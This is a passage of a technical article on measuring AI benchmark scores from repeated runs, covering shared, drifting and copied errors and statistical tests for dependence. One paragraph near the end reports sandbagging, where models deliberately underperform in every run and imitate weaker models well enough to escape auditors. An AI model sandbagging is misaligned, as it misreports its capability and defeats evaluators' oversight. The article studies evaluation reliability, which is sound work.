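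A shared error can also make the recovered distribution too narrow. If a tight token limit held strong checkpoints back more than weak ones, C would be negatively correlated with T. With a correlation of −0.5 and the same variances, T + C has a variance of 7, and the recovered standard deviation is 2.6.

Measurement scientists call this kind of error systematic. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and adds that it can be corrected once known. If C is independent of T, we can correct the distribution without knowing each unit's error by dividing the recovered characteristic function by χ. However, information about χ has to come from outside the recorded runs.

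Records of ranked runs have the same defect. If L and H are the lower and higher recorded scores of a unit, then

L = T + C + a
H = T + C + b

where a and b are the separate errors at those two ranks. C moves all of a unit's scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking and it cancels from every spacing. It also cancels from the ratio of characteristic functions from which Cho and colleagues recover the errors, because φ(s + t)χ(s + t) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Luo's argument from large gaps subtracts the likely error from H, which leaves T + C.

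Suppose the developer ran each checkpoint five times on its server and kept the best two scores. With normal errors, the average gap between them would be 0.668 × 2, or 1.34 points. From this gap an analyst would correctly infer that the separate errors have a standard deviation of 2, and would subtract 2.3 points from each checkpoint's best score. That correction gives the right mean, since C averages zero across servers. But after the analyst removed the variance from the separate errors, a variance of 13 would remain.

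This is often not a problem in the auctions that Cho and colleagues study, because anything that raises every bidder's valuation equally belongs in the common component. But someone evaluating a model usually wants to measure only part of what its runs have in common.

### An error common to all units

Suppose the same error B enters every score of every unit. For example, the marking might reject a valid answer format, which lowers each checkpoint's scores by three points. The recovered distribution then shifts down by three points, but its shape, its standard deviation and the ranking of the checkpoints stay the same.

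Adding units doesn't reduce this error, because the whole data set contains only one value of B. A confidence band would narrow around a curve in the wrong place. The error matters little when estimating spread, such as how much checkpoints from one recipe differ, but it matters a lot when estimating how many checkpoints exceed a threshold. If true scores are normal with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, 15.9% of checkpoints are above 63, but a loss of three points would make that share appear to be 2.3%. The error also matters when comparing two distributions from different versions of the marking.

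The shape stays the same only if every unit loses the same number of points. If timeouts instead reduced every score by 10%, a standard deviation of 3.0 would become 2.7.

A single cause often affects all units in common and also affects each one differently. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, separates these effects. One prompt may lead to harsher ratings than another for all responses, and it may also change how the responses rank. The tutorial counts only the change in ranking as "relative error", but both effects as "absolute error". Repeating a run with the same prompt and model does not average away the effects that reorder responses, because they stay the same from run to run.

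The same separation works for benchmark scores. Suppose a terse prompt lowers the scores of half the models by one point and the other half by five. The average loss is three points, so B is −3. Each model's loss differs from that average by two points, so C has a variance of 4. If the true scores have a variance of 9 and are unrelated to C, the recovered distribution will be three points too low and have a standard deviation of 3.6 instead of 3.

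### Errors that drift over time

Some errors change gradually instead of staying constant or being drawn afresh for each run. For example, a server may be busy for a few days. If we replace C with an error that always has a variance of 4 but whose correlation with its earlier value halves every day, the covariance between two runs of the same checkpoint d days apart is 9 + 4 × 2^(−d).

| Time between the two runs | Covariance | Recovered standard deviation |
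|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 3.61 |
| One day | 11.0 | 3.32 |
| Two days | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| One week | 9.03 | 3.01 |

With three daily runs, the covariance between the first and second would differ from the covariance between the first and third. Shuffling each checkpoint's runs would hide this difference by mixing all the pairs together, giving an average covariance of 10.67. Records therefore need to include the time of each run, although the order doesn't matter when errors are independent.

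If we wait longer between runs, as the table might suggest doing, the model itself may change. According to *Caching*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, a name such as gpt-5.5 can refer to different versions of a model over time, so two runs under that name might not have the same true score. Requesting a dated version avoids this problem.

The effect of drift that is the same for all units depends on the schedule. If every checkpoint has its first run on Monday and its second on Friday, the drift shifts all of Friday's scores by the same amount. The covariance between the two runs doesn't change, and the recovered distribution has the level of whichever day supplies X₁ in Kotlarski's formula.

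Now suppose the developer tests the checkpoints over a month, doing both runs of each on the same day, while scores fall steadily by seven points in total. If the dates are spread evenly over the month, this drift adds a variance of 7²/12, or about 4.1, to the differences between checkpoints. The drift is then an error common to both runs of a checkpoint, about as large as C in the first example. If the developer had chosen a random date for each run separately, the drift would have become ordinary run error.

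### Errors that items have in common within one run

Suppose that the developer from the first example chooses a new server at random for every run. The variances are still 9, 4 and 4, but each run now has its own server error:

X₁ = T + C₁ + ε₁
X₂ = T + C₂ + ε₂

Single runs still have a variance of 17, but because C₁ and C₂ are independent, the covariance is 9, and Kotlarski's formula recovers the correct distribution, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The intraclass correlation is 9/17, which is the actual reliability. The server error is now part of the run error, which has a variance of 8.

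A bad server might make twenty items fail together in one run. If the next run uses a different server, the errors are correlated across items but independent between runs, and the method still works. The method has trouble when the same server also handles the next run, because the errors are then correlated between runs too. These cases are easy to confuse because a single cause affects many results in both.

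Correlation between errors on different items in the same run makes the scores noisier. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 items and its errors are independent, a run's score has a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of errors in a run multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.01, which raises the standard deviation to 7.1 points. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to 12.2. An analyst would need more units to recover the same detail, but the estimates would still converge to the right distribution.

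An error bar calculated from individual items can be too small. Wang recommends estimating run noise by adding up the variances of single items, because this is much more precise than using overall scores. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, an estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one from the items. But Wang points out that the two methods measure the same thing only if the randomness acts separately on each question. This is true of the seeds used to sample answers but not of training seeds, which affect all of a checkpoint's answers together. With a correlation of 0.01 between items, the item-based method would give a standard deviation of 5 points when the true value is 7.1.

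Treating parts of a single run as separate runs is a worse mistake. An analyst with only one run of each checkpoint might split the items into two halves and use the half-scores as X₁ and X₂. Both halves would contain the same server error, so an error that is harmless when the runs are separate would become harmful. The same thing happens in Frederic Lord's model if items from a single run stand in for repeated attempts.

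Questionnaires have the same problem. Someone in a bad mood may answer many questions differently that day. Psychologists call this transient error. *Beyond alpha* (2003) found it in tests of cognitive ability, personality and emotional traits, especially in those of emotional traits. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, compares answers within one sitting, so it misses transient error and overstates reliability.

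### Copied outcomes

A second run adds no information if it returns the first run's answers. Suppose that true scores have a variance of 9 and run errors a variance of 8, and that for a quarter of the checkpoints the second score is a copy of the first. Copied pairs have identical errors, so the covariance between runs rises from 9 to 9 + 8/4 = 11. The recovered standard deviation is then 3.3 instead of 3, and the estimated error variance is 6 instead of 8. If every second score were a copy, the estimated error variance would be zero and the recovered standard deviation would be 4.1.

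Copying single answers has a similar effect on the distribution over items. If a model's success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two independent attempts per item would give one pass and one failure on a third of the items. If half of the second attempts were copies of the first, that share would fall to a sixth. The apparent variance of the success probabilities would double from 1/12 to 1/6, so the model would look more consistent than it is, with more items that it always or never solves. The estimate of pass@2 would fall from 0.667 to 0.583.

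Copies can come from reusing a random seed on an otherwise deterministic system, or from caching, in which software stores a model's response and returns it when the same request comes again. By default, Inspect's stored entries include the number of the "epoch", or repeat of the item, so repeats within one evaluation get different responses. AISI explains that users can switch this off with the per_epoch setting. Even with the default, launching the same evaluation again within a week, with caching on both times, should return the old responses, because the model, prompts and epoch numbers all match. Prompt caching by model providers doesn't copy answers, because it saves only the work of processing the input and the model still writes a new response.

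Wang found a possible case of artificially low noise. Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving language models, were more deterministic than expected and showed more variance between questions than other models did. Wang suspected faulty settings.

However, extreme success rates can also occur without copying. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mostly to problems that were very easy or very hard for the model, which is probably right. But they acknowledge that caching by the provider would violate their assumption of independence and that they did not monitor for it. Their checks could not detect a dependence that was the same across all runs.

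### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Runs are exchangeable if changing their order doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent runs with the same error distribution are exchangeable, and so are runs that share a constant error, even though their errors are correlated. Runs with drifting errors generally aren't, because neighbouring runs are more alike than distant ones.

De Finetti's theorem explains why exchangeable runs can completely hide a shared error. If the sequence of runs could continue forever and its order never mattered, then the runs are independent and identically distributed given some latent quantity θ. For passes and failures on one item, θ is a success probability. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) gives a more general version, in which θ can be more than a single number, such as a level together with a spread.

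*De Finetti theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, adds that this distribution is unique. So there is only one distribution to recover, but the theorem does not specify what θ consists of. In the example with variances of 9, 4 and 4, θ is T + C, and no number of runs on the same servers would separate T from C.

Suppose a model passes any item with probability 0.9 when a web tool works and 0.5 when it doesn't. The tool works for half of the items, chosen at random, and stays in the same state for all attempts at an item. With two attempts per item, the model passes both on 53% of items, one on 34% and neither on 13%. A benchmark with no tool would give the same results if the model passed half of the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The two cases would still match after a thousand attempts per item. If the tool instead had an independent 50% chance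 of working on each attempt, every item would have a success probability of 0.7, and the shares would be 49%, 42% and 9%.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a short exchangeable sequence that can't be extended and remain exchangeable. Suppose there are only two servers, one of which adds two points while the other subtracts two, and each checkpoint runs once on each server in random order. The two scores are exchangeable, but their server errors always have opposite signs. If the true-score variance is 9, the covariance between the scores is 9 − 4 = 5, so the recovered standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 3. A third run would have to reuse one of the servers, so its error couldn't be opposite to both earlier errors.

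Such exceptions get smaller as the possible sequence gets longer. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that if k runs belong to an exchangeable sequence of n, their joint distribution differs from one that fits de Finetti's description by at most k(k − 1)/n in the probability of any event. For two runs out of a possible 100, that limit is 0.02.

Whether a constant component counts as error depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the developer cared only about performance on the servers actually used, T + C would be the true score and 3.6 would be the right standard deviation. Vach and Gerke refuse to define the true value as the average of infinitely many replicates, because that average depends on how people produce the replicates. For example, when observers can see each other's readings, later readings tend to follow the first. Defining the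 true score relative to a stated set-up avoids this ambiguity, but even a perfectly recovered distribution of those scores may be a poor guide to capability.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts or tools. If a poor prompt holds a model back in every run, the loss becomes part of θ. The same happens if the model deliberately underperforms in every run, which is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which testers who relied on the models' outward behaviour failed to catch those that imitated a weaker model well. If every checkpoint capable of scoring above 70 consistently performed like one with a true score of 70, the recovered distribution would have a spike at 70 and nothing above it, however many runs were used.

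## Testing recorded runs for dependence

An error that stays the same in every run of a unit can't be detected from the scores, but most other kinds of dependence can. Most tests for them start from a table of one model's results, with a row for each of N items, a column for each of R runs, and a pass or fail in each cell. Some tests compare runs to directly check the independence that the recovery methods need. Others compare items within a run to look for a common cause that might carry over into the next run.

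### Comparing runs with one another

Cochran's Q tests whether some runs scored better than others by more than luck allows. If item i passes in cᵢ of the R runs, run j has Gⱼ passes, and the average run has G passes, then

Q = R(R − 1) × Σ(Gⱼ − G)² / Σcᵢ(R − cᵢ)

where the upper sum covers the runs and the lower one covers the items. If the runs differ only by luck, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, a standard reference curve whose mean is R − 1.

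Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items in each of four runs and 52 in a fifth. If 40 of the items have mixed results, each with two or three passes in five runs, the sum in the denominator of Q is 240 and Q is 4.3. The 5% threshold for five runs is 9.5, so luck easily explains the eight-point drop. If the fifth run had 46 passes, Q would be 13.1, which luck alone would exceed about 1% of the time.

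Q detects anything that raises or lowers scores across a whole run, such as a server failure. It misses a change that helps some items as much as it hurts others, because the run's total stays the same, and it misses anything that affects all the runs equally.

Q can also miss drift if the items were not run on the same schedule, so that one item's second run was on Monday and another's was on Thursday. The order of results within each item may still reveal the drift. For items with mixed results, the test compares how often adjacent runs agree with how often more distant runs agree. An item with the results pass, pass, fail, fail, fail agrees in three of its four adjacent pairs but in only one of its six other pairs, as it might if conditions had changed after the second run. Shuffling the results within every item many times shows how large a difference chance would produce.

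This check finds errors that last for a few runs and then fade. It fails if conditions change too quickly for consecutive runs to share them, or so slowly that all of an item's runs happen under the same conditions. It also requires the true order of the runs.

For whole-benchmark scores of many checkpoints, one can compute a separate covariance for each pair of runs:

Cⱼₖ = Σ(Xᵤⱼ − X̄ⱼ)(Xᵤₖ − X̄ₖ) / (n − 1)

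The test compares the covariances Cⱼₖ between checkpoints' scores in run j and their scores in run k. If errors are independent between runs, every Cⱼₖ estimates the variance of the true scores, so the covariances should be about equal. Drift makes the covariance fall as the time between runs grows, and a cache that copies answers from the first run into the second raises only C₁₂. An error that stays constant across each checkpoint's runs changes all the covariances by the same amount, so the test cannot detect it. The test needs at least three runs because two give only one covariance, whereas Kotlarski's formula needs only two runs.

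Testing for dependence also needs many checkpoints. In the earlier example of an error whose correlation halves every day, scores from three daily runs have a covariance of 11 between neighbouring days and 10 between the first and third. If the scores are normal, a straightforward test would need about 700 checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Comparing items within a run

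A run's score is an average over items, so its variance has two parts:

Var(score) = [Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + ΣCov(i, j)] / N²

where pᵢ is the model's chance of passing item i and the second sum covers every ordered pair of different items. If items err independently, the second sum is zero and only Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N² remains. The test divides the actual variance of the run scores by this predicted value. A ratio well above 1 means that items tend to fail together.

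With few runs, putting the observed success rate into pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes the predicted variance too low on average, by 20% with five runs. The unbiased estimate is cᵢ(R − cᵢ)/(R(R − 1)). With that estimate, the ratio of observed to predicted variance is exactly Q/(R − 1), so Cochran's Q and the variance test are the same test. A run in which many items fail together also has an unusually low score.

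The table shows how large the ratio must be to reach the 5% threshold. The last column gives the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of errors on 100 items. This correlation doubles the variance of the run scores.

| Runs | Ratio needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.37 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.88 | 48% |
| 30 | 1.47 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.24 | over 99% |

A high ratio shows that something affected many items at once. Kotlarski's formula may still apply, because it allows correlated items as long as the next run is independent. The next step is therefore to find out how long the cause lasted.

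An analyst can also look for common causes by splitting the items into two halves and correlating the half-scores across runs. If items err independently, this correlation is zero. In the example with 100 items and correlations of 0.01 between items, the half-scores have a correlation of 0.34, which takes about 70 runs to detect reliably. The variance test needs fewer runs, but the split-half test doesn't require results for single items, and the analyst can choose the halves to test a suspected cause. For example, if the suspected cause is the web tool, the analyst can split the items that need it into two groups and check whether the groups' scores rise and fall together.

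Language models sometimes pass these tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran 12 experiments on five small models and three question sets, with 30 to 100 runs in each experiment and a separate random seed for every answer. The variance of the number of correct answers was between 0.61 and 1.09 times the predicted variance. No experiment showed significantly more variance than predicted. Two showed significantly less, but neither difference was significant after a correction for all 48 tests.

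Ali then deliberately introduced dependence. In one experiment, each run placed five randomly chosen example questions and their answers before every item. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples, so scores on items with the same correct letter rose and fell together. The variance ratio was 1.51 over 100 runs.

In another experiment, all the items in a run shared one random seed, and the variance test missed the resulting dependence. The shared random numbers made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to choose the same letter on many items. If that letter was B, the model gained on items whose answer was B and lost on the others. These gains and losses cancelled in the total score, and the test's variance ratio was 0.83.

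A test based on correlations between single items did find the shared seed. It uses the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a number that grows when a group of items moves together. If n items all have a correlation of κ with one another, the largest eigenvalue of their true correlation matrix is 1 + (n − 1)κ, so many weak correlations add up to a visible effect. If the items are independent, noise alone should keep the eigenvalues below about

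(1 + √(N/R))²

where N counts only the items with clearly mixed results. For the shared-seed experiment this limit was 2.69, and the largest eigenvalue was 10.00. In all 12 experiments with separate seeds, it stayed below the limit.

The eigenvalue test can miss dependence too. In Ali's simulations with 173 mixed items and 100 runs, it always detected a weak influence that affected all the items, with correlations of about 0.025 between results. When a stronger influence affected only nine items, the test detected it in at most a quarter of simulations.

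In one of Ali's experiments, all the runs shared an error. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 55% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school mathematics problems and lowered its accuracy to 51.0%, from 90.3% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. The truncated runs looked just as independent as the others.

### Five runs of 16 models

Zhou and colleagues applied some of these checks to 16 models that people normally use through a provider. Each model attempted 99 problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, five times under a detailed prompt and five times under a minimal one. The site's automatic judge produced 15,840 results.

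Their main aim was to find out how much repeated runs improve a score. If V is the variance of the success probabilities across problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), the score from R runs on N problems has the variance

Var(score) = (V + W/R) / N

when the score is meant to describe performance on new problems of the same kind. More runs shrink only W/R. Even with unlimited runs, the variance can fall by no more than a factor of 1 + W/V, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Under the detailed prompt, it ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34. Repetition could therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. (The medians leave out two models with inconsistent settings.)

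The best number of runs depends on costs. If a new problem costs c_p and one attempt costs c_g, a fixed budget pays for fewer problems as R grows. Minimizing the variance under that constraint gives

R* = √(W × c_p / (V × c_g))

On this benchmark, repeats are worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88. This cost doesn't need to be known precisely. If a problem were ten times cheaper or more expensive than 88 attempts, using five runs would widen the interval by at most 9% compared with using the optimal number. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the better reason to repeat is to estimate V and W at all, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs to do so.

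A true score as defined here keeps the items fixed, so the ceiling does not limit its precision. V drops out and the variance is W/(NR), which keeps shrinking with more runs if they are independent. By this formula, the standard deviation of a single run is between 1.1 and 3.0 points, depending on the model. Pooling the 495 results for a model as if they were independent gives an interval about half the proper width for new problems and about twice the proper width for these 99.

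The checks found no evidence of dependence between runs. Average pass rates for the five run labels differed by at most 0.8 points under the detailed prompt and 1.4 under the minimal one. Cochran's Q, summed over 14 models, was 42.7 for the detailed prompt and 53.8 for the minimal one, each with 56 degrees of freedom, which gives average variance ratios of 0.76 and 0.96. No single model had a significant result. Among problems with mixed results, adjacent runs agreed 49.7% of the time and more distant runs 51.9%. This difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and drift would have made adjacent runs agree more often.

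However, neither check could have found slow drift. The five attempts at a problem were separate requests in one batch job, and Zhou and colleagues do not know the order in which the provider processed them. If the service had got worse over several hours, the late requests could have carried any mixture of labels. No label would then have scored lower than the others, and adjacent labels would have been no closer in time than distant ones. For the same reason, an hour of poor service would not have shown up as a low score for one run.

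Neither check can detect constant coupling, such as a provider returning the same stored answer five times, because both depend on problems with mixed results. Five copies of an answer all pass or all fail, so the problem adds the same amount to every run's total, adds nothing to the sum in the denominator of Q, and does not enter the comparison of adjacent runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to test independence record the time of each request or interleave the runs.

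### Why a high intraclass correlation is not evidence of dependence

The intraclass correlation in these data is V/(V + W), the reciprocal of the variance ceiling. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. These figures do not by themselves show that the runs were dependent.

Independent runs can produce an intraclass correlation of 0.74. Suppose a model solves half of the items with probability 0.93 and the other half with probability 0.07. Then the variance of success probability between items, V, is 0.185, the average variance within items, W, is 0.065, and the intraclass correlation, V/(V + W), is 0.74. Two results for the same item usually match because the item is easy or hard for the model. Given the item's success probability, the results are uncorrelated. The recovery methods require runs to be independent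 only given the true score.

Copied answers can also produce an intraclass correlation of 0.74. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent runs would have a correlation of 0.33. If a cache returned the first run's answer in every later run for 61% of the items, the correlation would rise to 0.74. The recorded results would look exactly like independent runs of a model that solves each of those items either always or never. Telling the two cases apart would require evidence beyond the results, such as the provider's logs or the text of the answers.

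The high agreement in Zhou and colleagues' data probably does come from the problems, because models run without a provider show similar agreement. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) ran ten models on their own workstation, five times each, on 28 tasks that involve particle-physics software. All five runs had the same outcome in 231 of the 280 combinations of model and task (82.5%), which a provider's cache cannot explain.

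Other benchmarks show much less agreement. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents that use scientific simulation software to answer 200 multiple-choice questions. In four runs of GPT-5.1 with tools, 59% of the questions had mixed results. This is evidence against widespread copying, but not against a shared error that only shifts the success probabilities.

### Coding agents and the size of run noise

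The largest set of repeated agent runs discussed here comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories, which are full records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned. The standard deviation of single-run scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose for all six pairs of model and scaffold, but with ten runs each, even the largest increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, could be chance. Two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens before taking different approaches, and only one solved the task.

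These data would suit Cochran's Q, and the comparison of adjacent runs if the run order is known. Bjarnason and colleagues report neither test. They tested whether run scores follow a normal curve, and 11 of the 12 combinations passed, but dependent scores can also follow a normal curve.

The published averages allow a rough variance test of two agents. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If p is the agent's probability of solving a given task, these figures put the average of p(1 − p) between about 0.083 and 0.100. The standard deviation of a run's score should then be 1.3 to 1.4 points if results on different tasks are independent. The actual value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 with the other scaffold, the same calculation predicts 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the actual value was 1.1.

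So there is no sign that these agents' tasks failed together, although ten runs would reveal only a fairly strong effect. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% probability, but their calculation assumes the runs are independent.

Run noise varies widely between benchmarks. The lowest figures here come from *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which ran a small vision-language model three times at temperature zero. The model did not produce a long chain of actions in which a small difference could grow. The table gives the standard deviation of a single run in percentage points.

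| Source | What ran | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *VANTAGE-Bench* | A vision-language model at temperature zero | below 0.5 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Coding agents on 500 tasks | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 models on 99 problems, from W | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| Singh and Vempati | Ten local models on 28 tasks | 3.4 on average |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* | GPT-5.1 with tools on 200 questions | 4.1 |

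Much of this variation reflects the number of items. If errors are independent across items and each run attempts every item once, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50/√N points, which is 2.2 for 500 items and 9.4 for 28. The standard deviation in the last row exceeds its limit of 3.5. With 59% of the questions mixed, the variance formula predicts only 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the ratio of observed to predicted variance is between 1.7 and 2.3. Failures may have been correlated across questions, but with four runs the ratio would have to exceed 2.6 to be significant.

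*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks, with the highest values on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The same limit casts doubt on the upper figure, because the standard deviation for 30 independent problems can be at most 9.1 points. Either the problems had a strong tendency to fail together, or the upper figure is the range between the best and worst seeds rather than a standard deviation. The second explanation seems more likely, since the paper also describes typical fluctuations as one or two correct answers, or 3 to 7 points.

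### From repeated runs to retrained networks

Researchers used the variance test on image classifiers before they used it on language models. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks in each of several settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the random seed within each setting. Jordan was therefore comparing separately trained networks instead of repeated runs of one network. He asked whether the networks that scored best on the 10,000 test images were really better.

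Networks trained for 64 passes through the training images made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of them classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Independence also implies that the test scores have a variance of Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N², which gave a predicted standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The actual figure was 0.149. For networks trained for four passes, the prediction was 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56.

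Jordan showed that the excess measures real differences between the networks. Draw two images at random and look at one particular network. Its errors on them are independent, and each has the same probability, which is the network's error rate over all images of that kind. Across many networks, errors on the two images are correlated only because some networks have lower error rates than others, and their average covariance equals the variance of those rates. The score variance contains N(N − 1) such covariances, divided by N², so

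variance of true accuracy = N/(N − 1) × [Var(score) − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N²]

This gives a standard deviation of 0.52 points after short training and only 0.033 after long training.

Jordan also split the test images into two halves. Long-trained networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing. The variances imply a correlation between the halves of about 0.03 after long training and 0.73 after short training.

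"True accuracy" here means accuracy on all images of the same kind, whereas the true score in the recovery methods is for a fixed set of items. A trained classifier gives essentially the same answers every time, so the standard deviation of 0.149 points among the long-trained networks reflects real differences on the fixed test set, but their accuracy on new images barely differs. Language models also vary from run to run, so if several checkpoints are run once each, excess spread in their scores could come from real differences between checkpoints or from a server error that affected every item in a run.

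Repeated training does not always produce models of nearly equal skill. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, of which the formula attributed 0.21 to real differences. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so it made sense to train that version several times and keep the best result. Real differences were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images, which is a reason for caution with benchmarks unlike a model's training data.

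*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, using the same recipe with different seeds, and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 items with no randomness in the answers. The scores varied between trainings by about twice the ±3.4 points expected from drawing 1,000 items at random. Independent errors could not explain this spread, because they would give the score a variance of Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N², which is never larger than the variance from drawing items at random. The trained models therefore probably differed in real quality, as Jordan's short-trained networks did.

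Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, come closer to Jordan's item-level data. They compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter language model that differed only in seed, at ten stages of training. The probability of a correct answer had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.078 for the median item and at least 0.215 for the noisiest tenth of items. After they adjusted for difficulty, items from HellaSwag, whose wrong answers are designed to look plausible, were about three times as noisy as items from MMLU.

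These figures describe each item separately. Haupt and colleagues assume that items are approximately independent for a given model and seed, but warn that items from one benchmark often share authors and topics. Jordan's formula could test the independence assumption on their data. With eight seeds, though, the variance ratio at any one stage of training would be significant only if it exceeded about 2.0.

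## Measuring errors that all the runs share

Developers can detect a shared error from scores only if its cause varies between runs. A developer who suspects that a slow server is affecting the scores has to run the checkpoint on other servers and compare the results. That comparison measures only the effects of conditions that differed between the runs.

### Crossed designs

Call a group of runs made under the same conditions, such as the same day, server and grader, a session. In a crossed design, every unit has runs in every session. The score of unit u in run r of session s is

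Xᵤₛᵣ = Tᵤ + Bₛ + Cᵤₛ + εᵤₛᵣ

As before, B is an error common to all units, C is an error common to all runs of one unit, and ε is a separate error for each run. B and C now take new values in each session. The true score T is the unit's average over all sessions that the stated set-up allows.

Psychologists call this framework generalizability theory. It is used to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher would find equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* splits the work into two studies. The first estimates the variance from each source, and the second uses those variances to predict how precise other designs would be.

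In the earlier example, T had a variance of 9, and C and ε each had a variance of 4. Two runs of a unit therefore have a covariance of 13 in the same session and 9 in different sessions. The difference, 4, is the variance of C. Single runs in a session have a variance of 17, and subtracting 13 leaves 4 for ε. B does not affect these figures because it moves all the units in a session equally, but its variance can be estimated from the differences between the sessions' averages.

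Separating C from ε takes at least two sessions with two runs in each. With one run per session, the covariance still gives 9 for T, but the remaining 8 could be any mixture of C and ε. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about single-run designs in its study of benchmarks that language models grade. It uses three runs for every combination of system, item and judge.

Suppose a developer runs each of 50 checkpoints twice in each of two sessions. If the errors are normal, the estimated variance of C has a standard error of about 1.2, so a true value of 4 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Adding checkpoints would improve this estimate. The estimated variance of B would be close to useless because it would rest on a single difference between two session averages, and only adding sessions would improve it.

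### One session or five

Once we know the variances, we can compare designs before paying for them. If a unit has R runs in each of S sessions, the error in its average has a variance of

4/S + 4/(S × R)

where the first 4 is the variance of C and the second is the variance of ε. (B is missing because it does not affect comparisons between units.) Five runs in one session leave an error variance of 4 + 0.8 = 4.8. One run in each of five sessions leaves 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The number of runs is the same, but the typical error falls from 2.2 points to 1.3.

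New sessions may cost extra if, for example, the developer has to rent and set up another server. If opening a session costs as much as k runs, the best number of runs per session is √(k × Var(ε)/Var(C)), by the same reasoning that Zhou and colleagues applied to new problems and repeats. If the variances are equal and opening a session costs as much as nine runs, the best number is three.

### Recovering the distribution from different sessions

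Pairs of runs from different sessions also restore the condition that Kotlarski's lemma needs, as in the earlier case of a new server for every run, provided that the session errors are independent of each other and of T. A developer with several runs per session can average the runs within each session and use the averages from two sessions as X₁ and X₂.

A crossed design can also recover the distribution of the session errors. Pairs from the same session give φ(t)χ(t), the characteristic function of T + C, and pairs from different sessions give φ(t). Dividing the first by the second gives χ(t), which would show, for instance, whether the servers fall into a good group and a bad group.

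The other methods benefit in the same way. If a developer runs each checkpoint in five separate sessions and publishes the best two scores, the errors are independent before the scores are ranked, as Cho and colleagues' theorem requires. If each attempt at an item runs in a fresh session, it succeeds with the item's average probability across sessions, so the binomial model holds again.

The common error B still matters because the session that supplies X₁ sets the level of the recovered distribution. The developer can either draw that session at random for each unit, which turns B into run error, or shift each session's scores so that all the sessions have the same average. In the second case, the level depends on the average of B over the sessions, which gets closer to zero as the developer adds sessions.

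Different sessions can still share a source of error, such as a server or a faulty grader used on both Monday and Friday. Their errors are then correlated, and the recovered distribution is too wide, as it was with drifting errors. The main design decision is therefore which sources of error to vary between sessions, which is easier if you know how large their effects usually are.

### Servers, limits and the time of day

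The agents in Terminal-Bench 2.0 work inside containers, which are isolated environments whose memory and processor time can be limited. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model under six different limits. The strictest killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit.

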